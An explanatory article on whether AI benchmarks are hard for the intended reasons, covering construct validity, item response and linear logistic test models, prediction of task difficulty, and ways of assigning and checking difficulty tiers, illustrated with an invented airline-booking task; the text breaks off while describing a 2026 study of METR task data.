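# Checking whether a benchmark is hard for the intended reasons: difficulty tiers and simplification experiments

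## What it means for a benchmark to be difficult on purpose

A benchmark is a set of problems that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Most recent benchmarks test large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on subjects that range from school mathematics to programming and customer service. Developers use the scores to check whether a new model improves on the last one, and policymakers use them to follow the technology's progress. Benchmark builders usually want hard problems, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish better models from worse ones. But a problem can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. The answer key may be wrong, or the instructions may omit something that no solver could guess. Researchers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or the problem is flawed.

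AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, as Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, they treat it as having mathematical reasoning. Users want to know whether the model can do mathematics and care little about the particular problems. Inferring that ability from the score requires separate support.

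### Tasks, scoring rules and harnesses

Each problem in a benchmark, called a task or item, consists of instructions, any accompanying materials, and a scoring rule that turns the solver's answer or actions into a mark. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark from 2021, the tasks are school arithmetic word problems, and a model earns the mark when its final answer exactly matches the answer key.

Benchmarks for agents have more parts. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps. It needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and observations and sets its limits during a test. The AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, testers usually run each task several times and report the share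 of runs that succeed.

In an invented benchmark task, a simulated customer asks an airline's assistant to move a flight to Lisbon to another day but does not say which day. The customer will name the 14th if the assistant asks. The harness gives the assistant the airline's forty-page policy on changes and a tool for looking up and altering bookings. When the conversation ends, the scoring rule compares the booking in the database with a stored correct version. The designers intend the missing date to be the hard part, because a careless assistant will pick a day instead of asking.

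Suppose a model passes 30 attempts out of 100. The other 70 all score zero, but they may have failed for different reasons. The model may lack the capability and rarely ask. It may ask, only for the booking tool to break. It may lose track of the rules in the forty pages and refuse a change that the policy allows. Or the checker may be too strict and compare the seat number as well as the date, so that a correct booking in seat 14C fails because the stored version has 22A.

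An extreme score can hint at which reading is right. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, a broken task is usually the cause, rather than an incapable agent. This rule of thumb from practice doesn't help with a score of 30%, where either reading could be right.

### Validity, and Messick's two threats to it

Psychologists and school testers faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and much of the vocabulary is theirs. The intended capability is what the designers say a score measures, and psychologists call it the construct. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". Scores depend on who takes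 the test and in what setting, as well as on the items. Strictly speaking, then, a benchmark can only be valid for a stated interpretation of its scores. The Lisbon task, for example, might give good evidence about one ability and poor evidence about another.

Construct-irrelevant variance, one of the two major threats Messick named, arises when a test is too broad, so that differences in score partly reflect something other than the construct. Irrelevant difficulty makes some scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge is written in such heavy prose that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. Irrelevant easiness makes some scores too high, as when a clue in the format gives the answer away or some test-takers already know the passage in a reading test. The airline task would have this second problem if the booking tool showed free seats only on the 14th, because an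 assistant that never asked would still choose the correct date and pass.

The other threat, construct under-representation, arises when a test misses important parts of the construct. If every task in the airline benchmark left out the date, but never the passenger's name or destination, an assistant could score perfectly by always asking "Which day?" first. The benchmark would also need some complete requests, where a question only wastes the customer's time. Anthropic likewise advises that agent tests in general include both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

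*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a competition that forbids calculators and uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those questions would not predict its performance with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment, so a trace of either does not invalidate a test. Its validity depends on how much of the score each threat accounts for and whether the score can still be interpreted as intended.

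### Intended, unintended and realised difficulty

Intended difficulty comes from a task's demand on the capability the benchmark is meant to measure, and unintended difficulty comes from anything else. This definition of unintended difficulty is slightly broader than Messick's account of irrelevant difficulty, which concerns obstacles that hurt some test-takers more than others. For example, a booking tool that breaks equally often for every model leaves their ranking roughly intact but lowers all their scores, which will mislead anyone who reads them as a measure of how often models ask for missing information.

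Realised difficulty is how hard a task turns out to be when solvers try it. Designers can plan a task's intended difficulty, but they have to observe its realised difficulty. A task they expect to be hard may prove easy because current models have learned to ask for missing dates, or every solver may fail a supposedly easy task because of a fault in the tool. Realised difficulty also depends on the solvers and the harness, so it can change even if the task stays the same.

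The 30% score can be far below the rate at which the assistant asks for the date. Suppose the records of all 100 attempts show that the assistant failed to ask in 25. In another 30 it asked and then the tool broke, in 10 it asked and then misapplied the policy, and in 5 it did everything right but the checker rejected the booking. The other 30 passed. The assistant therefore asked for the date in 75 of the 100 attempts, although its score was 30%. Real failures are rarely this easy to classify. A model may forget to ask because it has just worked through forty pages of rules, and then one failure has two causes.

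Whether an obstacle counts as intended depends on what the designers claim to measure. The table sorts the four causes of failure under two claims about the same airline task.

| Cause of failure | Claim: the score measures asking for missing information | Claim: the score measures applying a long written policy |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not ask for the date | Intended | Unintended |
| The booking tool breaks | Unintended | Unintended |
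| The policy document is long | Unintended | Intended |
| The checker rejects a correct booking | Unintended | Unintended |

Whether the missing date and the long policy are intended difficulties depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. If it tests whether a model can apply forty pages of rules, the missing date is a flaw in the request, and the designers should add it. If it tests whether the model asks for missing information, they should leave the date out and cut the policy to a page. The broken tool is unintended in both cases, though a benchmark of how agents recover from faults could include one on purpose, as long as there was another way to make the booking. The over-strict checker is a flaw whatever ability the benchmark tests, because it rejects work the assistant has already done correctly.

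Messick made the same point about reading. Heavy reading requirements distort a score meant to show subject knowledge, but they are relevant if testers only want to predict performance in a job that takes both reading and subject knowledge. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". Messick called the whole question "tricky and contentious", and testers still argue over which language demands belong in a school test.

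AI benchmarks produce disputes of this sort. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The scoring rule was too strict if the score is supposed to show how well an agent serves customers, but a benchmark meant to measure faithfulness to the airline's intentions might reasonably have failed the same solution.

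Wu, in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* (2026), describes an argument over a science task that asked agents to model photosynthesis in a leaf. The reference solution used one established family of equations, which the instructions did not name. Other choices that a plant physiologist could defend failed the checker, some badly. Wu refused to put the constants in the instructions, arguing that finding them is part of the science, but agreed that the instructions should name the family of equations. Agents then still had to look up and assemble the right equations, as intended, without having to guess which family the checker was based on.

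Wu's standard is that an expert who reasons correctly must be able to pass. Any sound task should meet this standard, but a task can meet it and still be hard for unintended reasons. An expert could pass the airline task despite its forty-page policy, but the policy's length would still be an unintended difficulty in a test of asking questions. Wu also admits to being tempted to defend every hidden detail as part of the challenge. This is easier when the claim about what a benchmark measures is vague. If the airline benchmark is said to measure "customer service ability", its designers can call almost any obstacle intended after they see the results, which is a good reason to ask for a precise claim beforehand.

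### How often benchmark builders state and defend the claim

Bean and colleagues studied how often builders do this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Human reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each article, covering the capability it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors drew from the results.

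Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the capability they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, like "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about two benchmarks in five used a widely agreed definition. Most articles (61.2%) treated the capability as a composite of several abilities, which makes it harder to say which obstacles belong in the test. Some (21.1%) required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can itself cause a model to fail.

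Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did. The reviewers accepted weak evidence, such as the use of real-world tasks or a suggestion by the authors that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs, so the figure counts arguments as well as experiments. Fewer articles compared the results with those of similar benchmarks (35.2%) or with human performance (32.4%), and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

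These percentages are approximate. One main reviewer coded each article. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the articles reviewed twice, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement matters most for questions of judgement, such as whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, before many of the agent benchmarks now in use appeared. There is little sign that the problem has since gone away. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices to support the validity of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

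Using more benchmarks is a partial remedy. Kearns argues that many measurements of mathematical reasoning should together give a better estimate than any one of them, even if each has flaws. That holds when the flaws are unrelated. If many benchmarks share an obstacle, such as a strict answer format, averaging their scores will not remove its effect.

For a single benchmark, Bean and colleagues recommend testing the incidental skills separately and controlling for their effect. GSM8K's creators had already partly done this by giving their model a calculator, so that arithmetic slips would not look like failures of reasoning. Researchers can also investigate why tasks are hard by changing them and running them again. In an information-removal test, they remove something a solver should need, such as the simulated customer's reply about the date, and see whether solvers can pass without it.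 In a simplification experiment, they remove an obstacle, such as by writing the 14th into the customer's request, and compare the new score with the full version's.

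## Measuring how hard a task is, and explaining why

Before researchers change a task to find out why it is hard, they need to measure how hard it is. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Some benchmark builders instead measure how long a person needs to complete the task. Like any measure of realised difficulty, both depend on the solver as well as the task.

The choice of solvers can also hide differences between tasks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 12 models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. It included four weaker models because strong models alone would have solved most of the questions, which would have made those questions look equally easy.

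### Item response models

School testers handle this problem by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the solvers together, from a table of who passed what. The two-parameter item response model, a common way of doing so, gives the probability that a solver passes a task:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the solver's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the solver has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. The log-odds of success are a(θ − b), and researchers can also measure gains in log-odds. Analysts usually set zero at the average ability of the solvers in their data, so even b is meaningful only relative to a population.

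For example, a model of average ability (θ = 0) and a stronger one (θ = 2) might attempt two tasks with the same difficulty but different discrimination.

| Task | Weaker model (θ = 0) | Stronger model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Task A (b = 1, a = 2) | 12% | 88% |
| Task B (b = 1, a = 0.5) | 38% | 62% |

Task A would look harder to a tester who had only the weaker model, while Task B would look harder to one who had only the stronger model. Both tasks have an average pass rate of 50% across the two models, but the gap between the models' pass rates is much larger on Task A.

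Low discrimination can be a sign of unintended difficulty. The psychologist Susan Embretson notes in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* that mental processes peripheral to what a test measures may lower an item's discrimination. Luck or a fault may be deciding many of the attempts on Task B. But the sign is unreliable, because analysts estimate a task's discrimination from the benchmark's other tasks. If most tasks in the airline benchmark had a forty-page policy, the tasks with the highest discrimination might be those that tested reading long documents.

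Zhou and colleagues used a version with two more parameters, which set a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling on the pass rate any solver could reach. The ceiling matters when a task is faulty. In the Lisbon example, the booking tool broke in 30 of the 75 attempts in which the assistant asked for the date, so an assistant that always asked and made no other mistake would pass only about 60% of the time. An analyst who left out the ceiling would mistake the tool's failures for extra difficulty.

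Their estimates also show that these benchmarks had become far too easy for newer models. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, had an estimated ability well above 3.0.

### How hard a task is and why it is hard

A difficulty of 1.0 doesn't show why a task is hard. The Lisbon task could have that value because of the missing date, the long policy or the strict checker, and the model would fit equally well in all three cases.

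In 1983, Embretson distinguished two kinds of evidence a tester might offer. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge people use to answer the items. Researchers study it by varying features of the items and observing how performance changes. Nomothetic span concerns what the scores correlate with, such as grades or scores on other tests.

If models that do well on the airline benchmark also do well on other customer service benchmarks, that is evidence about span. It is useful for prediction, but it can't show which processes lead to a pass, since models might do well on all of those benchmarks by working through long documents carefully.

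Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, illustrate evidence about construct representation with the Abstract Reasoning Test, in which people find the figure that completes a grid by working out the rules that govern its rows and columns. Embretson designed the items from a theory that people try simple rules before complex ones and have to keep track of them all. The theory implies that an item should be harder when people have to go through more rules to solve it and when it contains more separate elements.

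For 150 items taken by a large sample of young adults, those two features, which were meant to make the items hard, explained 57.5% of the variance in difficulty. Adding incidental features of the display, such as distorted or overlapping shapes, raised the figure only to 61.2%. Few AI benchmarks have a comparable analysis, because their builders rarely start from a theory of what makes one task harder than another.

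### Predicting difficulty from a list of operations

The linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, turns such a theory into a formula. Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, explain how it works. Experts first list the operations that the items require and fill in a table showing how many times each item needs each one. The model then treats an item's difficulty as a weighted sum:

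bᵢ = qᵢ₁η₁ + qᵢ₂η₂ + … + qᵢₚηₚ

Here qᵢⱼ is the number of times item i needs operation j, and ηⱼ (eta) is the difficulty added by each use of that operation. The experts supply the q values, and the analyst estimates the η values from people's answers. The basic model assumes that all items discriminate equally well, but Embretson later developed a version in which features can also affect discrimination.

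Suppose a missing date adds 1.2 to a task's difficulty in the airline benchmark and a long policy adds 0.8. A task with both should have a difficulty of 2.0. If its difficulty is 3.0, the list of operations is missing something, such as a tool that breaks more often when the policy is long. To check a whole test, the analyst compares the difficulties calculated from the operations with those estimated directly for each task.

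Fischer tried this on 29 calculus problems, using eight operations such as differentiating a polynomial or applying the quotient rule. Six of the eight contributed significantly to difficulty, and the rebuilt difficulties correlated at 0.87 with the direct estimates, accounting for about three quarters of the variance.

Models that fail to explain difficulty are just as useful for finding unintended difficulty. Kubinger listed the steps that a university statistics exam seemed to require, such as checking whether data were paired, and found that they did not explain how hard the questions were. The model fitted only after he added each question's position in the booklet and the length of its text, which have nothing to do with statistics. In a study of reading comprehension, Embretson and a colleague found that difficulty depended more on choosing between the answer options than on the passage.

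An analyst who keeps adding factors until the model fits may be fitting quirks of one sample, so Baghaei and Kubinger ask for a fresh sample to confirm any list of factors revised this way. Mistakes in the experts' table also badly distort the estimates.

### What text features reveal about MMLU

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, September 2026) applied this approach to MMLU, a widely used AI benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Paquin and Jain estimated each question's difficulty by fitting the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 openly available AI models. When they split the AI models into two random halves, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99, so the estimates depend little on which models were chosen.

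They then tried to predict the difficulties from nine features of the question's text, including the length of its chain of reasoning words, the complexity of its grammar, the rarity of its vocabulary and the density of named people and places. Together, the features explained about 3.6% of the variance in difficulty, compared with 57.5% in the reasoning test. Some of this gap is expected, because the reasoning test's items were all of one type and followed a theory, whereas MMLU mixes law, medicine, algebra and many other subjects.

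Other predictors did better than the nine features, but all were weak. Paquin and Jain measured them by cross-validation, which tests predictions on questions left out of the fitting. The nine features had an R-squared (the share of variance explained) of 0.033, and eight features of the answer options reached 0.068. Similarly, the options mattered more than the passage in the reading tests. A text encoder, a small language model that converts the question and its options into numbers, reached 0.127, and the name of the subject alone reached 0.135.

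The encoder missed some information that the text contains. Adding the subject's name raised the figure to 0.160, and a reader can usually tell the subject from the question. Paquin and Jain therefore overstate the encoder's result when they treat it as a ceiling on what any method could recover from the text. A larger language model might recover more, but most of what makes one MMLU question harder than another remains unexplained.

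They also conclude that MMLU mainly tests recall of facts rather than reasoning. The low figures are consistent with this, because a question's wording doesn't show whether a model has learned the fact it needs. But the figures would be equally low if the questions needed insights that no surface feature captures, or if many answer keys were wrong.

The rest of their case compares science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects with all the others, treating STEM subjects as heavier on reasoning and the others as heavier on recall. They acknowledge that this is a rough proxy. College biology, for example, is a STEM subject full of facts, while formal logic falls outside STEM. When they estimated a separate ability for each group, the two abilities correlated at 0.965, or 0.977 by a second method. Both figures are reliably below 1, and the model with two abilities predicted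 unseen answers better than the model with one. But a correlation of 0.965 means the abilities share about 93% of their variance, so a model's standing on one group nearly determines its standing on the other.

Other differences between the groups were not robust. Under the strictest test, only one of the nine text features had a clearly different effect between groups. Named people and places were associated with harder questions in STEM but made no difference elsewhere. Choosing the top 50 models by overall score would miss 22% of the top 50 for STEM, but the figure was about the same for random groups of subjects of the same size.

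The correlation doesn't refute the recall claim either. It describes how scores vary across models, which is evidence about nomothetic span, but recall and reasoning could be different processes that both improve as models grow. The models in the study ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and almost any two abilities will rise together over such a range. An earlier experiment that Paquin and Jain cite gives more direct evidence, because it changed how the models answered instead of correlating their scores. Letting models reason step by step did not improve their MMLU scores, and sometimes lowered them, but it helped greatly on a successor, MMLU-Pro.

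### Predicting the difficulty of coding tasks

Features of the task predict much more about difficulty in programming. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) studied 45,769 tasks in which an agent had to fix a problem in an existing code repository and pass its tests. All the attempts, an average of 4.8 per task, used one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in one harness, OpenHands. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt and never solved 32.5%.

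Al-Haque and Johnson used 54 features of the reference solution, the repository and the written instructions to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.863 on tasks held back from training. AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same features explained about 41% of the variance in pass rates.

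Features of the reference solution alone gave an AUC of 0.846, and features of the repository alone gave 0.839. The strongest predictors were the number of lines the solution deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between them. Features of the instructions, such as the number of pronouns per sentence, gave only 0.599, though they mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty.

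This does not prove that the tasks are hard for good reasons, even though scattered edits in a large repository resemble real engineering. The 45,769 tasks came from only 1,553 repositories, and tasks from one repository could land in both the training and the test data. The repository features may therefore have partly identified particular repositories, including any whose tests were broken. The third of tasks that were never solved may also include faulty ones, and correctly predicting failure on those would still raise the measured accuracy. Al-Haque and Johnson also caution that the results describe a single agent, and that a short reference solution can take a lot of reasoning to find.

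In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used results from many agents on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro ask agents to fix reported problems in real software, GSO asks them to make programs faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives them command-line tasks. Ge and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty with an item response model, then trained predictors of that difficulty from an encoder's numerical output and from a language model's ratings of the task on factors such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether a given agent solves a task held out from training.

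| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | With task features | With difficulty estimated from all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The features closed about 30% to 55% of the gap between predicting with no information about a task and predicting with agents' actual results on it. Predictions were weaker when a whole benchmark was left out of training, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.74, so part of what the method learns about difficulty is specific to each benchmark.

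The written instructions mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model's ratings of the problem statement alone gave 0.786, against 0.845 when the model also saw the solution, the tests and the repository. Al-Haque and Johnson had counted grammatical features, while a language model can judge what the instructions mean. Their finding that instructions hardly matter may therefore be due more to the features they chose than to the tasks.

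### Disabling parts of the model

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) altered the model rather than the benchmark. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recalling details from a passage, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers with degrees reviewed a sample of the questions and picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

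For each ability, Kim and colleagues estimated which of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) mattered most for answering those questions. They set the top 1.024% of the weights in one type of layer to zero and ran ten benchmarks again. Their Ability Impact Score is the accuracy lost, divided by the original model's margin over chance:

Impact = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

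If a model scores 65% on four-option questions and drops to 61%, the impact is 4/40, or 0.10.

The results often failed to match the benchmarks' labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model tested, removing the weights for long-term knowledge had a larger impact on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, than removing those for quantitative reasoning (0.091 versus 0.060). On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, removing the weights for deductive reasoning had an impact of 0.019, compared with 0.033 each for temporal reasoning and everyday cause and effect.

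These differences are small, and all ten removals hurt performance on GSM8K, with impacts from 0.044 to 0.091. Kim and colleagues checked their questions with the volunteers and showed that removing weights from all layers did far more damage. Neither check measures how much accuracy the model would lose from removing the same number of weights at random, so some of the measured impact may be general damage. The method also requires access to a model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models, and Kim and colleagues applied it to only three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

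Even a cleaner result wouldn't show what makes the task hard. If the airline score fell after someone removed the weights for recalling details from a passage, the assistant might have been using those weights to remember the customer's request or to find a rule on page 31 of the policy. A test of asking for missing information should measure only one of these abilities.

### From prediction to cause

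A feature can predict difficulty without causing it. Embretson warns that features of existing test items tend to occur together. For example, in grid puzzles, the way the figures overlap is correlated with the number of rules. In a statistical model, the effect of one feature may then appear to be the effect of the other. She proposes writing new items that combine every number of rules with every type of display.

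Coding tasks have the same problem. Fixes that touch many places may be hard because the agent has to coordinate the edits, or because large changes more often come with vague instructions and tests for behaviour the instructions don't mention. Ge and colleagues say their experiments are predictive and can't settle such questions, and they propose building versions of a task that differ in only one respect. For the Lisbon task, that would mean cutting the policy to one page, still leaving out the date, and running the same models again.

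## How difficulty tiers are assigned and checked

Benchmark builders often sort tasks into difficulty tiers, such as easy, medium and hard, before anyone has measured how hard each task is. The labels affect how people interpret the results. Passing 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones shows that a model has reached the limit of some ability only if the hard tasks demand more of that ability. Builders assign tiers in several ways, each based on a different assumption about what makes a task hard.

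### Building harder tasks by recipe

The most direct way to assign difficulty tiers is to generate tasks from a template and raise a setting that makes them harder. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with planning puzzles. In one kind, an agent fills the empty slots in a course timetable of five days and seven periods. It chooses from 25 courses for each empty slot, and only one is correct. Each slot has its own conditions, such as a price of at most 460, and the whole timetable has others, such as a total price of at most 10,895. Some wrong courses break the slot's own conditions, so the agent can rule them out immediately. The rest are decoys, which meet the slot's conditions but break a limit on the whole timetable.

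The designers set two numbers for each task: how many slots are empty (from 1 to 21) and how many decoys it has in total (from 0 to 25). Adding empty slots increases the number of steps, while adding decoys makes the agent reason about the whole timetable instead of one slot at a time. The generator accepts a decoy only if it breaks an overall limit for every combination of choices in the decoy slots before it, when all later slots hold their correct courses. This guarantees a single solution, because any timetable that contains decoys has only correct courses after its last decoy and so must break a limit.

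Assigning tiers by construction assumes that the setting changes little besides the demand on the intended capability. But extra slots also lengthen the record the agent must track and give its tools more chances to fail.

CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code, makes tasks harder by withholding information. At the easy level, the agent receives the code's output and only has to answer questions about it. At the medium level, it gets a Dockerfile (a recipe for setting up the right software) with instructions, and must run the code itself. At the hard level, it gets neither, and must install the software and work out the right command from the documentation. Each paper appears at all three levels, so differences between papers can't explain why the hard level is harder. This assumes that a competent solver could find or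 work out whatever is missing. If a program runs only with one old version of a library, and nothing in its files identifies that version, the hard level partly tests guessing.

### Human time and expert judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, labels its tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. Most are programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. METR uses a continuous scale instead of named tiers, and fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time:

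P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is the two-parameter item response model with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty. For example, with base-2 logarithms and a β of 1, a model with a four-hour horizon should pass 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour tasks.

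This method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for a model. A person might need three hours to copy figures from two hundred forms, but a model could do it in a minute. The times also depend on who the builders count as skilled.

Other benchmark builders rely on expert judgement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers of this kind assume that problems requiring more training for people are also harder for models. This may not hold, since a model trained on the research literature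 might easily recall an obscure theorem but make a mistake in a long undergraduate calculation.

### Selecting tasks that models fail

Builders can also use existing models' results to decide whether a task is hard enough. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, wanted tasks that agents could not do reliably without a "skill", a document that gives an agent instructions and knowledge for one type of work. Each of their 20 tasks has several variants with different data or wording, for a total of 100. They ran one agent ten times on each variant without a skill and required it to pass at most five times. That agent or a stronger one then had to succeed at least once with a human-written skill.

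A variant can meet the rule by luck when it is tested with only ten runs. An agent with a true pass rate of 60% on a variant will pass five or fewer of ten runs about 37% of the time. Requiring every variant to meet the rule makes a lucky result much less likely. If their results were independent, five such variants would all meet it by luck less than 1% of the time. In the finished benchmark, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 10.2% of the time without skills and 74.5% with human-written skills.

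Requiring at least one success on each task removes impossible tasks, which would otherwise look like the hardest. Assigning tiers by failures alone would put tasks with wrong answer keys in the top tier.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) instead uses past failures to choose a smaller set of tasks for ranking new agents. The method keeps only tasks with a past pass rate between 30% and 70%. If p is the chance that an agent passes a task, the information that the result gives about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but only about 0.05 at 5%, so a tier that nearly every agent fails is poorly suited to comparing them. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. It didn't suit SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only 4 of its 65 tasks fell in that range.

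Selecting tasks by failure assumes that the tasks past models failed will also be hard for new ones. Ndzomga found that this holds better for rankings than for scores. When the agents came from an unfamiliar harness, the R-squared for predicting their full scores from a subset of tasks dropped from 0.90 to 0.65, while the predicted rankings stayed close to the real ones. A tier that one set of agents passes 30% of the time may therefore have a very different pass rate in another harness. Because the builders used those agents' failures to define the tiers, testing the order of the tiers requires new results.

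### A perfect order for the wrong reason

Whatever method the builders use to assign tiers, scores should fall from each tier to the next harder one for most solvers, not just on average. Many builders stop after checking this, but it is weak evidence that the tiers measure what they are supposed to.

Suppose the designers of the airline benchmark define their tiers by how many details the customer leaves out, with one missing in the easy tier, two in the medium and three in the hard. Requests with more missing details tend to involve more complicated trips, for which the airline has longer policies. As a result, the policies are five pages long in the easy tier, twenty in the medium and forty in the hard. One model scores 86% on the easy tier, 60% on the medium and 31% on the hard, and every other model also does best on the easy tier and worst on the hard. The designers then test the first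 model on every combination of policy length and number of missing details.

| Missing details | 5-page policy | 20-page policy | 40-page policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% (easy tier) | 62% | 33% |
| Two | 85% | 60% (medium tier) | 32% |
| Three | 84% | 59% | 31% (hard tier) |

Scores fall from each tier to the next, as intended, but document length accounts for nearly all of the drop. When the policy's length is fixed, going from one missing detail to three lowers the model's score by two or three points. When the number of missing details is fixed, going from five pages to forty lowers it by 53. Before the designers ran the extra combinations, they had only the three scores from tiers where length and missing details increased together, so they couldn't have told which one caused the drop.

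Builders should check that the tiers keep the same order of difficulty when length and format are held constant. Real benchmarks often don't show whether they do. In τ²-bench, for instance, Yang and colleagues found that telecom tasks were the hardest of three customer service domains for each of three models, but these tasks also took 59.6 steps on average, more than twice as many as airline or retail tasks.

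### Two controls in AgentCE-Bench

AgentCE-Bench uses a grid like the one in the invented example. It pairs six possible numbers of empty slots with nine possible numbers of decoys, which gives 54 combinations. Each combination appears once in each of six subject areas, such as meal planning and staff rotas, for a total of 324 tasks.

Yang and colleagues varied the number of empty slots and the number of decoys one at a time, testing Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With no decoys, the number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the number of empty slots. With 15 empty slots, all three models' scores fell as the number of decoys rose from 0 to 25. Over the whole grid of settings, the models scored 36.1%, 46.0% and 74.7% respectively, and scores generally fell as either number rose. Subject mattered less, with the largest model scoring between 68.5% and 79.6% in every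 area.

The test with 15 empty slots is the most important because it shows that decoys make a task harder even when the number of slots to fill stays the same. The airline tiers lacked this kind of evidence. The test is less informative about exactly where each model starts to fail, because each combination has only six tasks. One extra success raises a combination's score by 17 points, so differences between neighbouring combinations may be luck.

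The two controls also interact. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a task has five empty slots and 15 decoys, with 7, 5, 2 and 1 decoys in four of the slots and none in the fifth. After ruling out every course that breaks a slot's own conditions, the agent still faces 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 possible timetables. If all 15 decoys were in a single slot, it would face only 16. The same number of decoys can therefore leave many more timetables to check when more slots are empty.

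A fault in the tools can make difficulty tiers look better. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues made the tools randomly reject 10% or 30% of a larger Qwen model's calls. Its scores fell across the grid, most on tasks with many empty slots and decoys. Unreliable tools would thus widen the gap between easy and hard tasks for a reason unrelated to planning, and a builder who judged by that gap would think the tiers had improved.

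### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

Claims that a model can handle four-hour tasks or research-level mathematics compare it with people. They make sense only if tasks that are harder for people are generally also harder for models. A benchmark that tests whether agents ask for missing details doesn't need human and model difficulty to match, since most people would find all three airline tiers easy.

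METR assumes such agreement in its curves, but individual tasks depart from them. Models fail some tasks that people finish quickly and pass others that take people a long time. In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data looked for a pattern in these exceptions. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 factors, mostly with a yes or no. The factors included whether the agent could easily check its own score, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, and whether the task resembled the models' training data.

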